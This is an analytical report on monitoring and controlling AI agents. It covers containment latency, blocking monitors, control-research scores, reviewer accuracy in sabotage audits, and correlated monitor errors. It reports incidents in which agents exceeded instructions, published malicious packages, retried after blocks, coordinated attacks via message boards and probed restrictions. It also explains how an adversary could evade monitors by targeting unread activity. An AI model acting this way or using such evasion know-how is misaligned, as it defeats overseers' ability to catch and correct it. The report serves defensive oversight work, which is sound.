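Suppose that agents take harmful steps at a rate of λ an hour, that a monitor independently flags each step with probability *r*, and that staff stop the agents *D* hours after the first flag. On average, the first flag comes at step 1/*r*, and the agents take another λ*D* steps before containment. The expected number of harmful steps is therefore

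1/*r* + λ*D*.

The table below assumes a monitor that flags half of all harmful steps. The rate of 10 an hour is invented. The rate of 290 an hour comes from Hugging Face's forensic analysis, which counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

| Time from first flag to containment | Steps at 10 an hour | Steps at 290 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 | 7 |
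| 30 minutes | 7 | 147 |
| 5.5 hours | 57 | 1,597 |
| 3 days | 722 | 20,882 |

The monitor's recall hardly affects the larger numbers. With a three-day delay at 10 steps an hour, a perfect monitor would reduce the total only from 722 to 721, and responding six minutes sooner would reduce it by the same amount. At 290 steps an hour, a monitor that flags 1% of harmful steps and gets a response in half an hour allows about 245 steps, fewer than the 291 allowed by a perfect monitor with a one-hour response.

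The company can also start with the number of harmful steps it could accept, *N*, and work out how quickly it has to respond:

*D* ≤ (*N* − 1/*r*)/λ.

If an organization could accept 20 steps and its monitor flags half of them, it has 1.8 hours to respond at 10 steps an hour, but less than four minutes at 290 steps an hour. People cannot reliably investigate an alert in four minutes, so at the faster rate software would have to pause the agents automatically, and people would investigate afterwards.

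OpenAI's new targets are slower than this. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a problem, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. At the rate of the Hugging Face attack, agents could take about 290 actions in that hour. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page, which would help at night but would not shorten the time staff have to decide.

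Both targets also leave out any delay before the monitor reads the transcript. In March, OpenAI's monitor for coding agents reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their end, which is quick for a short session. But the runs in Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor that waited for the end could have started reading more than a day after the first harmful step. For long sessions, the monitor has to read the transcript while the agent is still working.

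The formula assumes a constant rate, but the rate can rise when agents recruit each other. According to Greenblatt, more than 50 agents posted on the July message board within a few hours of its first message. About 1,200 used it over the following days, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If a group of agents started at 10 steps an hour and doubled its rate every hour, a response time of 5.5 hours would allow about 640 further steps, compared with 55 at a constant rate. The first few hours are therefore especially important when agents can communicate.

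### Harm that nobody can undo

Counting steps makes sense when each step does a similar amount of harm and staff can reverse the harm. In the first hours of 20 July, for example, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created. Finding the accounts sooner would have saved work, but the delay didn't prevent their removal. Staff can also replace stolen passwords, but they can't undo the leak of a private file.

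An incident in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows how quickly a disclosure can become permanent. OpenAI had told an agent working on a public machine learning challenge to post its results only to the company's internal Slack. The agent also submitted them to the challenge's public page. Although OpenAI closed the submission quickly, other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries cited it. The result was harmless, but a leaked password or dangerous piece of research would have spread the same way.

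In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour, during which 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. A response within 30 minutes might have prevented some of those downloads, but not necessarily the one that led to the theft of a security company's credentials.

If a single step can do unacceptable damage, *N* has to be below 1. No offline monitor can achieve this because 1/*r* is never less than 1. A blocking monitor stops the step with probability *r*, so its recall matters much more than that of an offline monitor with a slow response.

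The protection a blocking monitor gives also depends on whether the agent can keep trying after a block. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of harmful attempts. If the agent can keep trying, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the first block ends the session, the chance that a harmful act gets through stays at 10%, because the agent gets a second attempt only if the monitor missed the first.

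Anthropic tested how its models would respond to blocks by replaying parts of the incidents with auto mode, which lets an agent continue after a block. Claude Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target, but Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. After three blocks in a row, auto mode asks the user what to do, which should limit these repeated attempts if the user is paying attention.

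### What blocking costs

A blocking monitor delays harmless actions too. One of the Opus 4.7 runs had more than 2,000 actions. If each check took three seconds, 2,000 checks would add 100 minutes, which would lengthen a 10-hour run by about 17% and a 34-hour run by about 5%. That delay seems reasonable for agents with access to sensitive systems, though a company might not want to accept it for every agent that edits a document.

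False alarms can be a bigger problem. At auto mode's measured false-positive rate of 0.4%, a monitor would wrongly block about eight actions in a harmless session of 2,000. An agent can often work around a block by choosing another action. But if every block ended the session, the chance of reaching the end would be 0.996²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.03%. For 95% of these sessions to finish, the monitor could wrongly block only about one harmless action in 39,000.

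The real-time classifier that Anthropic deployed for evaluations in August uses the stricter response. According to Anthropic, it blocks any action it flags before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It looks for only a few kinds of behaviour, which makes a very low false-positive rate easier to achieve, but it will probably miss other kinds of harm.

Anthropic's existing cybersecurity classifiers were too broad to use for blocking. Even on the agent's actions alone, they flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three incidents Anthropic tested them on. A blocking monitor for this work has to distinguish an attack on the intended target from an attack on somebody else's computer.

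During training, a model may learn to evade the classifier instead of avoiding the behaviour if blocked actions lower its reward. Anthropic modified the version of the classifier used in training to reduce this incentive. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built the classifier, and at the end of August some still needed manual review or an updated version. Much of this delay came from adding the safeguard in a hurry, so other developers could avoid some of it by building one before they need it.

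OpenAI has tried a less drastic approach for agents that work for days at a time. Its monitor reads the whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of actions so far, and can pause the session and ask the user to look. This can catch a plan whose individual steps seem harmless, and a false alarm delays the session instead of ending it. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious, then adjusted it to interrupt less often. The length of the delay depends on how soon the user responds. If the monitor pauses an agent just after its user goes to bed, a false alarm could delay the work by eight hours.

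A company can limit the drawbacks of blocking by holding an action for review only when reviewing it later would be dangerous. If an agent reads a public web page, the review can usually happen offline. Deleting data, publishing anything outside the company, changing permissions and using somebody else's credentials are better candidates for a check beforehand. The company should still read the rest of the transcript afterwards, since it may have misjudged which actions were safe.

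### Whether a monitor gets a second chance

Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would usually give offline monitors more than one chance, and supports this with a calculation in a footnote. The calculation assumes that the model has *n* good opportunities to attack and attacks at the rate that makes exactly one attack most likely. The footnote gives the probability of either no attack or at least two as (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹.

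That formula is wrong, because it gives the probability of exactly one attack. The correct one is

P(never or at least twice) = 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹.

Anthropic's figures, including the 63% for large *n*, are nevertheless right.

The larger problem is still that most of the 63% is cases with no attack. The monitor's usefulness depends on what happens when there is an attack. The table below shows this for a monitor that independently flags half of all attacks, when there are many opportunities.

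| Average number of attacks | Never attacks | Attacks once | Attacks at least twice | Chance of a flag if any attack occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 51% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 62% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 82% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 96% | 92% |

Anthropic is right that a model would struggle to set its attack rate so that it attacks exactly once. But a model that attacked much less often would also usually give the monitor only one chance to catch it.

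The assumption that attacks are independent is questionable, though relaxing it can help Anthropic's case. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a flaw that makes it attack twice on average, and otherwise it never attacks. The average is still one attack, but the chance of a second attack after a first rises from 42% to 69%. That chance would fall if a model deliberately attacked once and then behaved perfectly. Anthropic considers this very unlikely in its models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Its argument excludes attacks that change a model's weights or prompts to discourage later attacks.

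The incidents of 2026 mostly fit Anthropic's expectation that misconduct would be repeated. Opus 4.7 attacked the same organisation in four runs, and OpenAI's agents kept looking for ways around their restrictions for months. However, companies are more likely to discover repeated misconduct than a single act, so these cases cannot show how common single acts are.

They also show that a monitor can repeat the same mistake. At the 1% flag rate from Anthropic's replay of the Mythos 5 incident, the formula would predict a flag after about 100 actions. That is too optimistic. Ordinary traffic triggers flags about as often, so a reviewer would have had little reason to single this run out. The agent's reasoning also kept misleading the monitor, so further actions gave the monitor few new chances to catch the agent.

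More chances help only if someone acts on them. If each flag leads to containment with independent probability *q*, the 1/*r* in the formula becomes 1/(*rq*). A monitor that flags half of all harmful steps would then need eight steps instead of two if staff acted on only a quarter of its flags. People at OpenAI noticed warning signs in May, June and early July, but did not stop the agents for good on any of those occasions. OpenAI's new rule of pausing first when staff are unsure should raise *q* considerably, but it would also interrupt some harmless work.

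## How the safety and usefulness scores of AI control research compare

AI control researchers usually summarise a safeguard with two scores. Safety is the chance that no seriously harmful act succeeds when the agent is trying to commit one. Usefulness is the share of the agent's ordinary work that still gets done with the safeguard in place. Security teams instead measure how each part of a working system performs, such as how much activity it reads and how quickly people respond. A monitor can look excellent in control experiments but mediocre on the security teams' measures, mostly because the experiments tend to leave out failures that happen outside the monitor.

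### What the two scores measure

According to UK AISI, a typical experiment simulates a workplace where an agent has legitimate work to do (main tasks) and opportunities to pursue harmful objectives (side tasks). *LinuxArena*, a 2026 collection of such tests, has 906 main tasks and 92 side tasks in 10 public software environments. The main tasks are ordinary software engineering, and the side tasks include stealing data and bypassing access controls.

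Researchers usually measure usefulness with the ordinary model and safety with a version that they have instructed to attack. The details vary, but in simplified form:

usefulness = main tasks completed with the safeguard / main tasks completed without it

safety = 1 − (attacks that succeed undetected / attacks attempted)

Neither score means much alone, since a company that switched off all its agents would have perfect safety and no usefulness. Milder restrictions involve the same trade-off. In *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, Lim (2026) simulated an AI system that helps handle payment disputes and found that narrowing its permissions could make it safer but less useful. Researchers call the operational and financial burden of such precautions the control tax.

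Usefulness depends on both the false-positive rate and what happens after a flag. A false alarm that ends the session reduces usefulness far more than one the agent can get around by trying another action. With offline monitoring, usefulness stays close to 100% at any false-positive rate, because nobody interrupts the agent.

The false alarms still take up reviewers' time, which a usefulness score doesn't measure. Phuong and colleagues list five costs of control: building a safeguard, maintaining it, running it, doing the research behind it, and "velocity cost", which covers any delay, friction or lost capability for the agent. A usefulness score mainly measures velocity cost.

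When researchers measure usefulness with a well-behaved agent, the score also leaves out the work a company would lose after catching a misbehaving one. A company that caught its agent attempting something serious would probably stop using that model for a while, and a four-week pause would lose about 8% of a year's work. That could easily exceed the work lost to false alarms.

### The nearest counterparts

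| Security measure | Nearest counterpart in control research | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Technique coverage | The range of side tasks in a benchmark | A security team often counts the techniques its rules should recognise, while control researchers run attacks and count how many succeed |
| Activity coverage | None in most benchmarks; Phuong and colleagues set a target for it | A benchmark's monitor normally has access to every run |
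| Recall | The share of attacks that the monitor catches | Control researchers have the attacker try to avoid detection |
| False-positive budget | The audit budget, and lost usefulness | Usefulness also depends on what happens after a flag |
| Reviewer performance | Usually none | Benchmarks usually count an attack as caught once it reaches a reviewer |
| Dwell time | None in clock time | Pramod and colleagues measure timing by position in the transcript |

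Recall and the false-positive budget are the easiest to compare across the two fields, because both can run the same monitor on the same transcripts and set the same limit on false alarms. The other rows are harder to compare because control scores often rely on assumed values that a security team would measure.

### Worst cases and observed cases

For a model to cause harm, Anthropic points out in its April 2026 assessment, it has to attempt a harmful action and the attempt has to succeed. In symbols:

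P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

A safety score of 90% means that a harmful attempt by the model has a 10% chance of succeeding. If the chance of an attempt were 1 in 1,000, the overall risk would be 1 in 10,000, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely an attempt is. Control researchers avoid the problem by assuming that the model will try.

Phuong and colleagues go further and treat every copy of an untrusted model as an adversary. They assume that all the copies share one goal and do their best to coordinate and avoid oversight. They don't expect real models to be this hostile, but they prefer to overestimate the danger because they are planning for a case where efforts to align the model have already failed.

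Testing a monitor against deliberate attacks is a sensible way to evaluate a last line of defence, but it predicts near-term incidents poorly. Records of real incidents are better for that, because they show which failures happen and roughly how often. A benchmark made up of deliberate attacks doesn't measure whether a monitor catches accidents, such as the deletion of cluster jobs that Anthropic's pipeline failed to bring to a researcher's attention. A company that cared only about its safety score might even tune its filters to discard such cases.

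A worst-case score is also only as severe as the attacks researchers manage to produce. In *LinuxArena*, a monitor running on the small model GPT-5 Nano was allowed to wrongly flag 1% of the agent's steps. The rate of undetected sabotage was 42% when Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker and 97% on a set of attacks written by people. A stronger monitor would probably do better against both, but the 42% was far below the worst case. *Back to Basics* (2026) warns that control evaluations may generally overestimate monitors, partly because measured safety falls when attackers choose when to attack.

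A safety score applies only to the monitor and attacker that were tested. Researchers who publish one should say how capable the attacker was, what it knew about the monitor and how much effort went into its attacks. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a rise from 58% to 90% came from a better monitor or weaker attacks.

### Full coverage, perfect reviewers and no clock

Researchers who build both the agent's environment and the monitor can easily let the monitor read everything. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes checking all of a model's outputs as the most straightforward basis for a control safety case, a structured argument that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model were misaligned. The argument has to cover every output, so anything the monitor doesn't read needs some other protection.

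Many organisations cannot meet this condition. Lim, who advises on AI safety and has worked in payments, considers companies that rent a model from a vendor. They may have no access to the model's internal traces or complete logs, and the vendor may change the model without telling them. Lim argues that earlier estimates of the control tax assume complete observation, and proposes adding a second term for the cost of making up for missing access:

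total control tax = cost of control with full access + cost of substituting for missing access

The second term might include audits, contracts or a narrower role for the agent. It can be infinite, because no amount of money will replace some kinds of access.

Lim tested the idea with 1.35 million simulated cases, covering 20 levels of access and 10 ways of controlling the agent. Complete logs helped the company understand what had happened, but to stop a risky action it needed a checkpoint that actions had to pass through before they ran. The simulation shows that a company can copy a protocol from a research paper and get much less safety from it, just because it cannot see or stop the same things as the researchers. It provides no evidence about how often real payment systems fail.

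Phuong and colleagues, who are planning for a real company, treat coverage as something to measure. They would start by monitoring a small representative sample of agents' activity and increase coverage to about 99% as the potential for harm grows. They calculate that with a random 25% sample, there is a 99% chance of monitoring at least one attempt by an adversary that makes more than 15. But a monitor can miss an attack that it reads. If it has 90% recall and its misses are independent, a 99% chance of catching at least one attempt requires about 18 attempts.

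The assumption about reviewers is less realistic. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, with a human expert playing the role of a misaligned AI. The expert carried out 10 AI safety projects honestly and produced 12 sabotaged versions with misleading conclusions. Twenty-five auditors then did 104 audits, with 90 minutes for each. They had the full research record and AI assistance, and could run their own experiments.

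The auditors did little better than guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.5. Their AUC was 0.59, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.77. At one threshold, they flagged 51% of the sabotaged projects they audited and 31% of the honest ones. They fully identified a planted flaw in only 17% of their opportunities. For 16 of the 33 flaws, no auditor made even a partial identification.

This test was hard because the saboteur already knew the honest result of each project and the auditors' experience varied. Reviewers would presumably recognise a deleted database much more easily. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, security analysts recognised 79% of real threats from their own workplace. A company therefore needs to estimate reviewer accuracy separately for each kind of harm, and it should not assume accuracy close to 100% for subtle research sabotage.

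False alarms would make the reviewers' task harder still. In the study, auditors knew that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. Shenoy and colleagues estimate that if only 1% were sabotaged and the auditors performed equally well, about 1.6% of flagged projects would contain sabotage. Few research teams would keep investigating colleagues' or agents' work if so few flags were correct.

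Control experiments also often leave out delay, because they end with the agent's task and give the same result whether a reviewer would have needed a minute or a month. Pramod and colleagues come closer to measuring it. They credit a monitor only if its first flag falls between the agent's first commitment to anything harmful and the action that carries out the harmful goal. On requests that a user had split into innocent-looking parts, most monitors had a recall of 78% to 96% at the 10% false-positive limit. When the flag also had to fall inside this window, the monitors scored only 14% to 50%.

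A four-message grace period raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points, so the results depend considerably on how strictly researchers judge the timing of a flag. Nearly all of the difference came from flags that were too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. Scoring by dwell time would give very different results for these cases. Security teams usually welcome a warning before the harm begins, unless it is a false alarm that happened to precede real harm.

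Position in a transcript is also a poor substitute for time. The window for these split-up requests was typically 10 messages long. Ten actions could take an agent an hour, but at the pace of the Hugging Face attack they would take about two minutes. Phuong and colleagues use clock time, with a target that falls from a week to 24 hours or less as the danger grows. But they measure from when the monitor flags the behaviour, so a flag that arrived three weeks after the harmful act could still meet the 24-hour target.

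### One deployment scored both ways

In a hypothetical example, a company's monitor catches 90% of planted attacks and flags 1% of harmless transcripts. In a control test, the company's agents complete 200 main tasks without the monitor and 198 with it. If a flagged attack counts as stopped, the safety score is 90% and the usefulness score is 99%.

In daily use, the monitor reads 84% of agent activity. A filter keeps 80% of the harmful cases that the monitor flags, and reviewers correctly recognise 90% of those they receive. If harm is equally common in read and unread activity, 100 harmful acts would go through the system like this:

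| Stage | Rate at this stage | Harmful acts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor reads the activity | 84% | 84 |
| Monitor flags it | 90% | 76 |
| Filter keeps the flag | 80% | 60 |
| Reviewer recognises the harm | 90% | 54 |

The company finds 54% of harmful acts, even though none of the four rates is very low. Delay reduces the benefit further. If staff respond soon enough to prevent the damage in two-thirds of those cases, they prevent the damage from 36% of all harmful acts.

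The company can also use these figures to choose what to improve. A perfect monitor would raise the 54% to 60%. Improving the filter from 80% to 95% would raise it to 65%, and increasing coverage to 99% would have almost the same effect. A team that looked only at the control score would work on the monitor, because only the monitor's failures appear in that score.

The total depends on the kind of harm. If research sabotage is as subtle as in the study by Shenoy and colleagues, reviewers might recognise 51% of cases instead of 90%, which would lower the total to 31% even if the monitor kept its 90% recall. If the harm is concentrated on poorly monitored surfaces, so that harm-weighted coverage is 28%, the total falls to 18%.

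Repeated attempts complicate the comparison. If an agent makes five independent attempts, the company has a 98% chance of detecting at least one, but still only a 54% chance of detecting the first. A security team might reasonably report the 98% as its chance of discovering a misaligned agent. Control researchers would use the 54%, or a lower figure that accounts for delay, because they are asking whether any harmful attempt succeeded. The 98% matters more when the company can reverse the damage, and the 54% when it can't.

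An adversary that knew which 16% of activity the monitor did not read could reduce both figures to zero. The 54% is an average over harmful acts that happen regardless of the defences. A company that expects carelessness from its agents can plan around that average, but one worried about deliberate sabotage also needs to know the lowest detection rate an agent could find and use.

### What past attackers cannot show

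Security metrics have a weakness too, because teams usually calibrate them on attackers they have already seen. A short median dwell time shows that defenders typically found last year's intrusions quickly, but an agent that had read about the defenders' methods might avoid what made those intrusions easy to find.

Shenoy and colleagues found suggestive evidence that being able to choose among attacks helps an attacker. After producing each sabotaged project, the saboteur rated how easy it would be to detect. In the two attacks rated hardest to detect, no human or AI auditor identified any of the planted flaws, even partly. But the auditors were no less suspicious of these projects than of the others, and two attacks are far too few for a reliable estimate. The result suggests that a clever saboteur may be better at hiding the cause of a bad result than at making the project look honest.

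Past data are also less informative when every agent is a copy of the same model. Phuong and colleagues put the share of employees who are insider threats at less than 0.1%, but point out that nearly all of a company's agents could be threats if their model is misaligned. A hypothetical company that runs 10,000 agent sessions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, should expect about 10 harmful sessions and would almost certainly have at least one. If there is instead a 0.1% chance that the shared model is misaligned and every session is harmful, the expected number is still 10, but the actual number will be either 0 or 10,000.

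A clean record is good evidence against the first possibility, but much weaker evidence against the second if the misaligned model is waiting for a better opportunity. Review capacity also becomes a different problem, because a team that can handle 10 incidents a year may have no plan for 10,000 at once.

Shared failures can help defenders too. Phuong and colleagues note that a company can apply what it learns from testing one model to all its copies, so it can justify far more testing than it could for a single employee. One clear detection could also lead the company to stop every copy. Anthropic adds that a complicated plan would have to spread between copies through text that monitors or people can often read. It thinks someone would probably notice a plan that reached hundreds of copies over a few days. That seems plausible, but noticing the behavior doesn't by itself stop it. People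 at OpenAI saw their agents' message board in May 2026, and agents were using another one in July.

### When monitors make the same mistakes

The monitors may also be copies of the same model. A second monitor is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that relying on one model at every stage makes the monitors' mistakes less independent.

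Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much independent judgement several copies provide. They had groups of AI agents bet on which of two answers to a question was correct, and calculated the correlation ρ between the agents' errors. A ρ of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means that the agents always fail together. The effective number of independent forecasters among *N* agents is

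*N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

For copies of the same model, ρ was about 0.68, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more agents hardly helped, because the formula's result cannot exceed 1/ρ. Across different models, ρ was 0.40, and ten agents were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The researchers traced much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a common training method that teaches models to give answers people prefer.

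The same correlations show what a second monitor might add. If two monitors each miss a share *m* of attacks, the chance that both miss the same attack is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

If two monitors each missed 10% of attacks independently, both would miss 1% of attacks. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.40 between their misses, that would rise to 4.6%, and with 0.68 to about 7.1%. At 0.68, a second copy would catch less than a third of the attacks the first missed, and it would add its own false alarms. These figures are only illustrations, because Begin and colleagues used fairly small models and general-knowledge questions, and the correlation on sabotage could be higher or lower.

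Buying the second monitor from another company may help less than it seems, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different providers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. This is a problem because companies will want to use their most capable models as monitors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers can overstate how diverse the models are, and that an audit has to compare how they behave.

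Human audits seem to vary more than AI audits in which flaws they find. Shenoy and colleagues scored auditors on the planted flaws they identified, with half credit for a partial answer. Combining two human audits raised the average score from 22% to 34%, while combining two different auditing procedures that both used Claude Fable 5.1 raised it from 37% to 45%. If the audits had been independent and every flaw equally hard to find, the scores would have risen to about 39% and 60%. The second human audit therefore provided about 70% of the gain expected under those assumptions, and the second AI audit only about 36%. The comparison is rough because it covers only 33 flaws from one saboteur, but it supports keeping some people in the process even when a model performs better alone. People and models also each found flaws that the other group missed entirely.

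Claude models both did the work and scored it during the training and testing of Mythos Preview, so Anthropic checked whether they were deliberately cooperating. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which were selected without using the models' scores. They found few important misses and no sign of intentional tampering. Anthropic also tested whether a model acting as a monitor would overlook misconduct by another copy, and saw nothing concerning, though it describes these tests as small and probably not very realistic. These checks are fairly good evidence against widespread collusion, but much weaker evidence about rare attacks that every copy would honestly misjudge.

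Using different kinds of evidence may help more than adding another model. In one exercise, Anthropic's alignment audit failed to detect a model that the company had trained to misbehave, but its monitoring detected the harmful behaviour.

### What each field should borrow

Control researchers should test the whole system. They could run their attacks through a company's real logs, filters and reviewers, and report how many attacks the company stopped in time. GovAI's proposed figures on coverage, review, escalation and delay would show where the remaining attacks got through. Researchers should also include some accidents and overeager rule-breaking among the side tasks, since companies see these failures most often.

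Evaluators should measure latency from the harmful act until someone contains it. Some tests of long-running agents need to last for days and include attacks at night and at weekends. These tests would be expensive, but a company could run them for only a few representative attacks and use ordinary benchmarks for the rest.

Security teams should let their testers adapt to the defences. A tester could study the monitor, choose the weakest surface and try again after each failure, while the company records how much time and information the tester had. The company would then report the lowest detection rate alongside the average. In the hypothetical deployment, it would publish 54% for harm that isn't planned around the monitor and 0% for an attacker that knows which activity the monitor doesn't read.

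Teams should also report usefulness with every improvement in detection. Otherwise, they could shorten dwell time by interrupting so much work that employees look for ways to avoid the monitor. Phuong and colleagues expect agents to tolerate interruptions better than people do, so strict checks may reduce usefulness less for agents than experience with employees suggests. A company can measure the reduction by running the same main tasks with and without the checks.

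Both fields need to repeat their tests when the model changes. Human attackers usually change their methods gradually, so last year's results remain partly useful. But a company can replace the model behind all its agents in a day, and the monitor's blind spots may change that same day if it runs on the same model.
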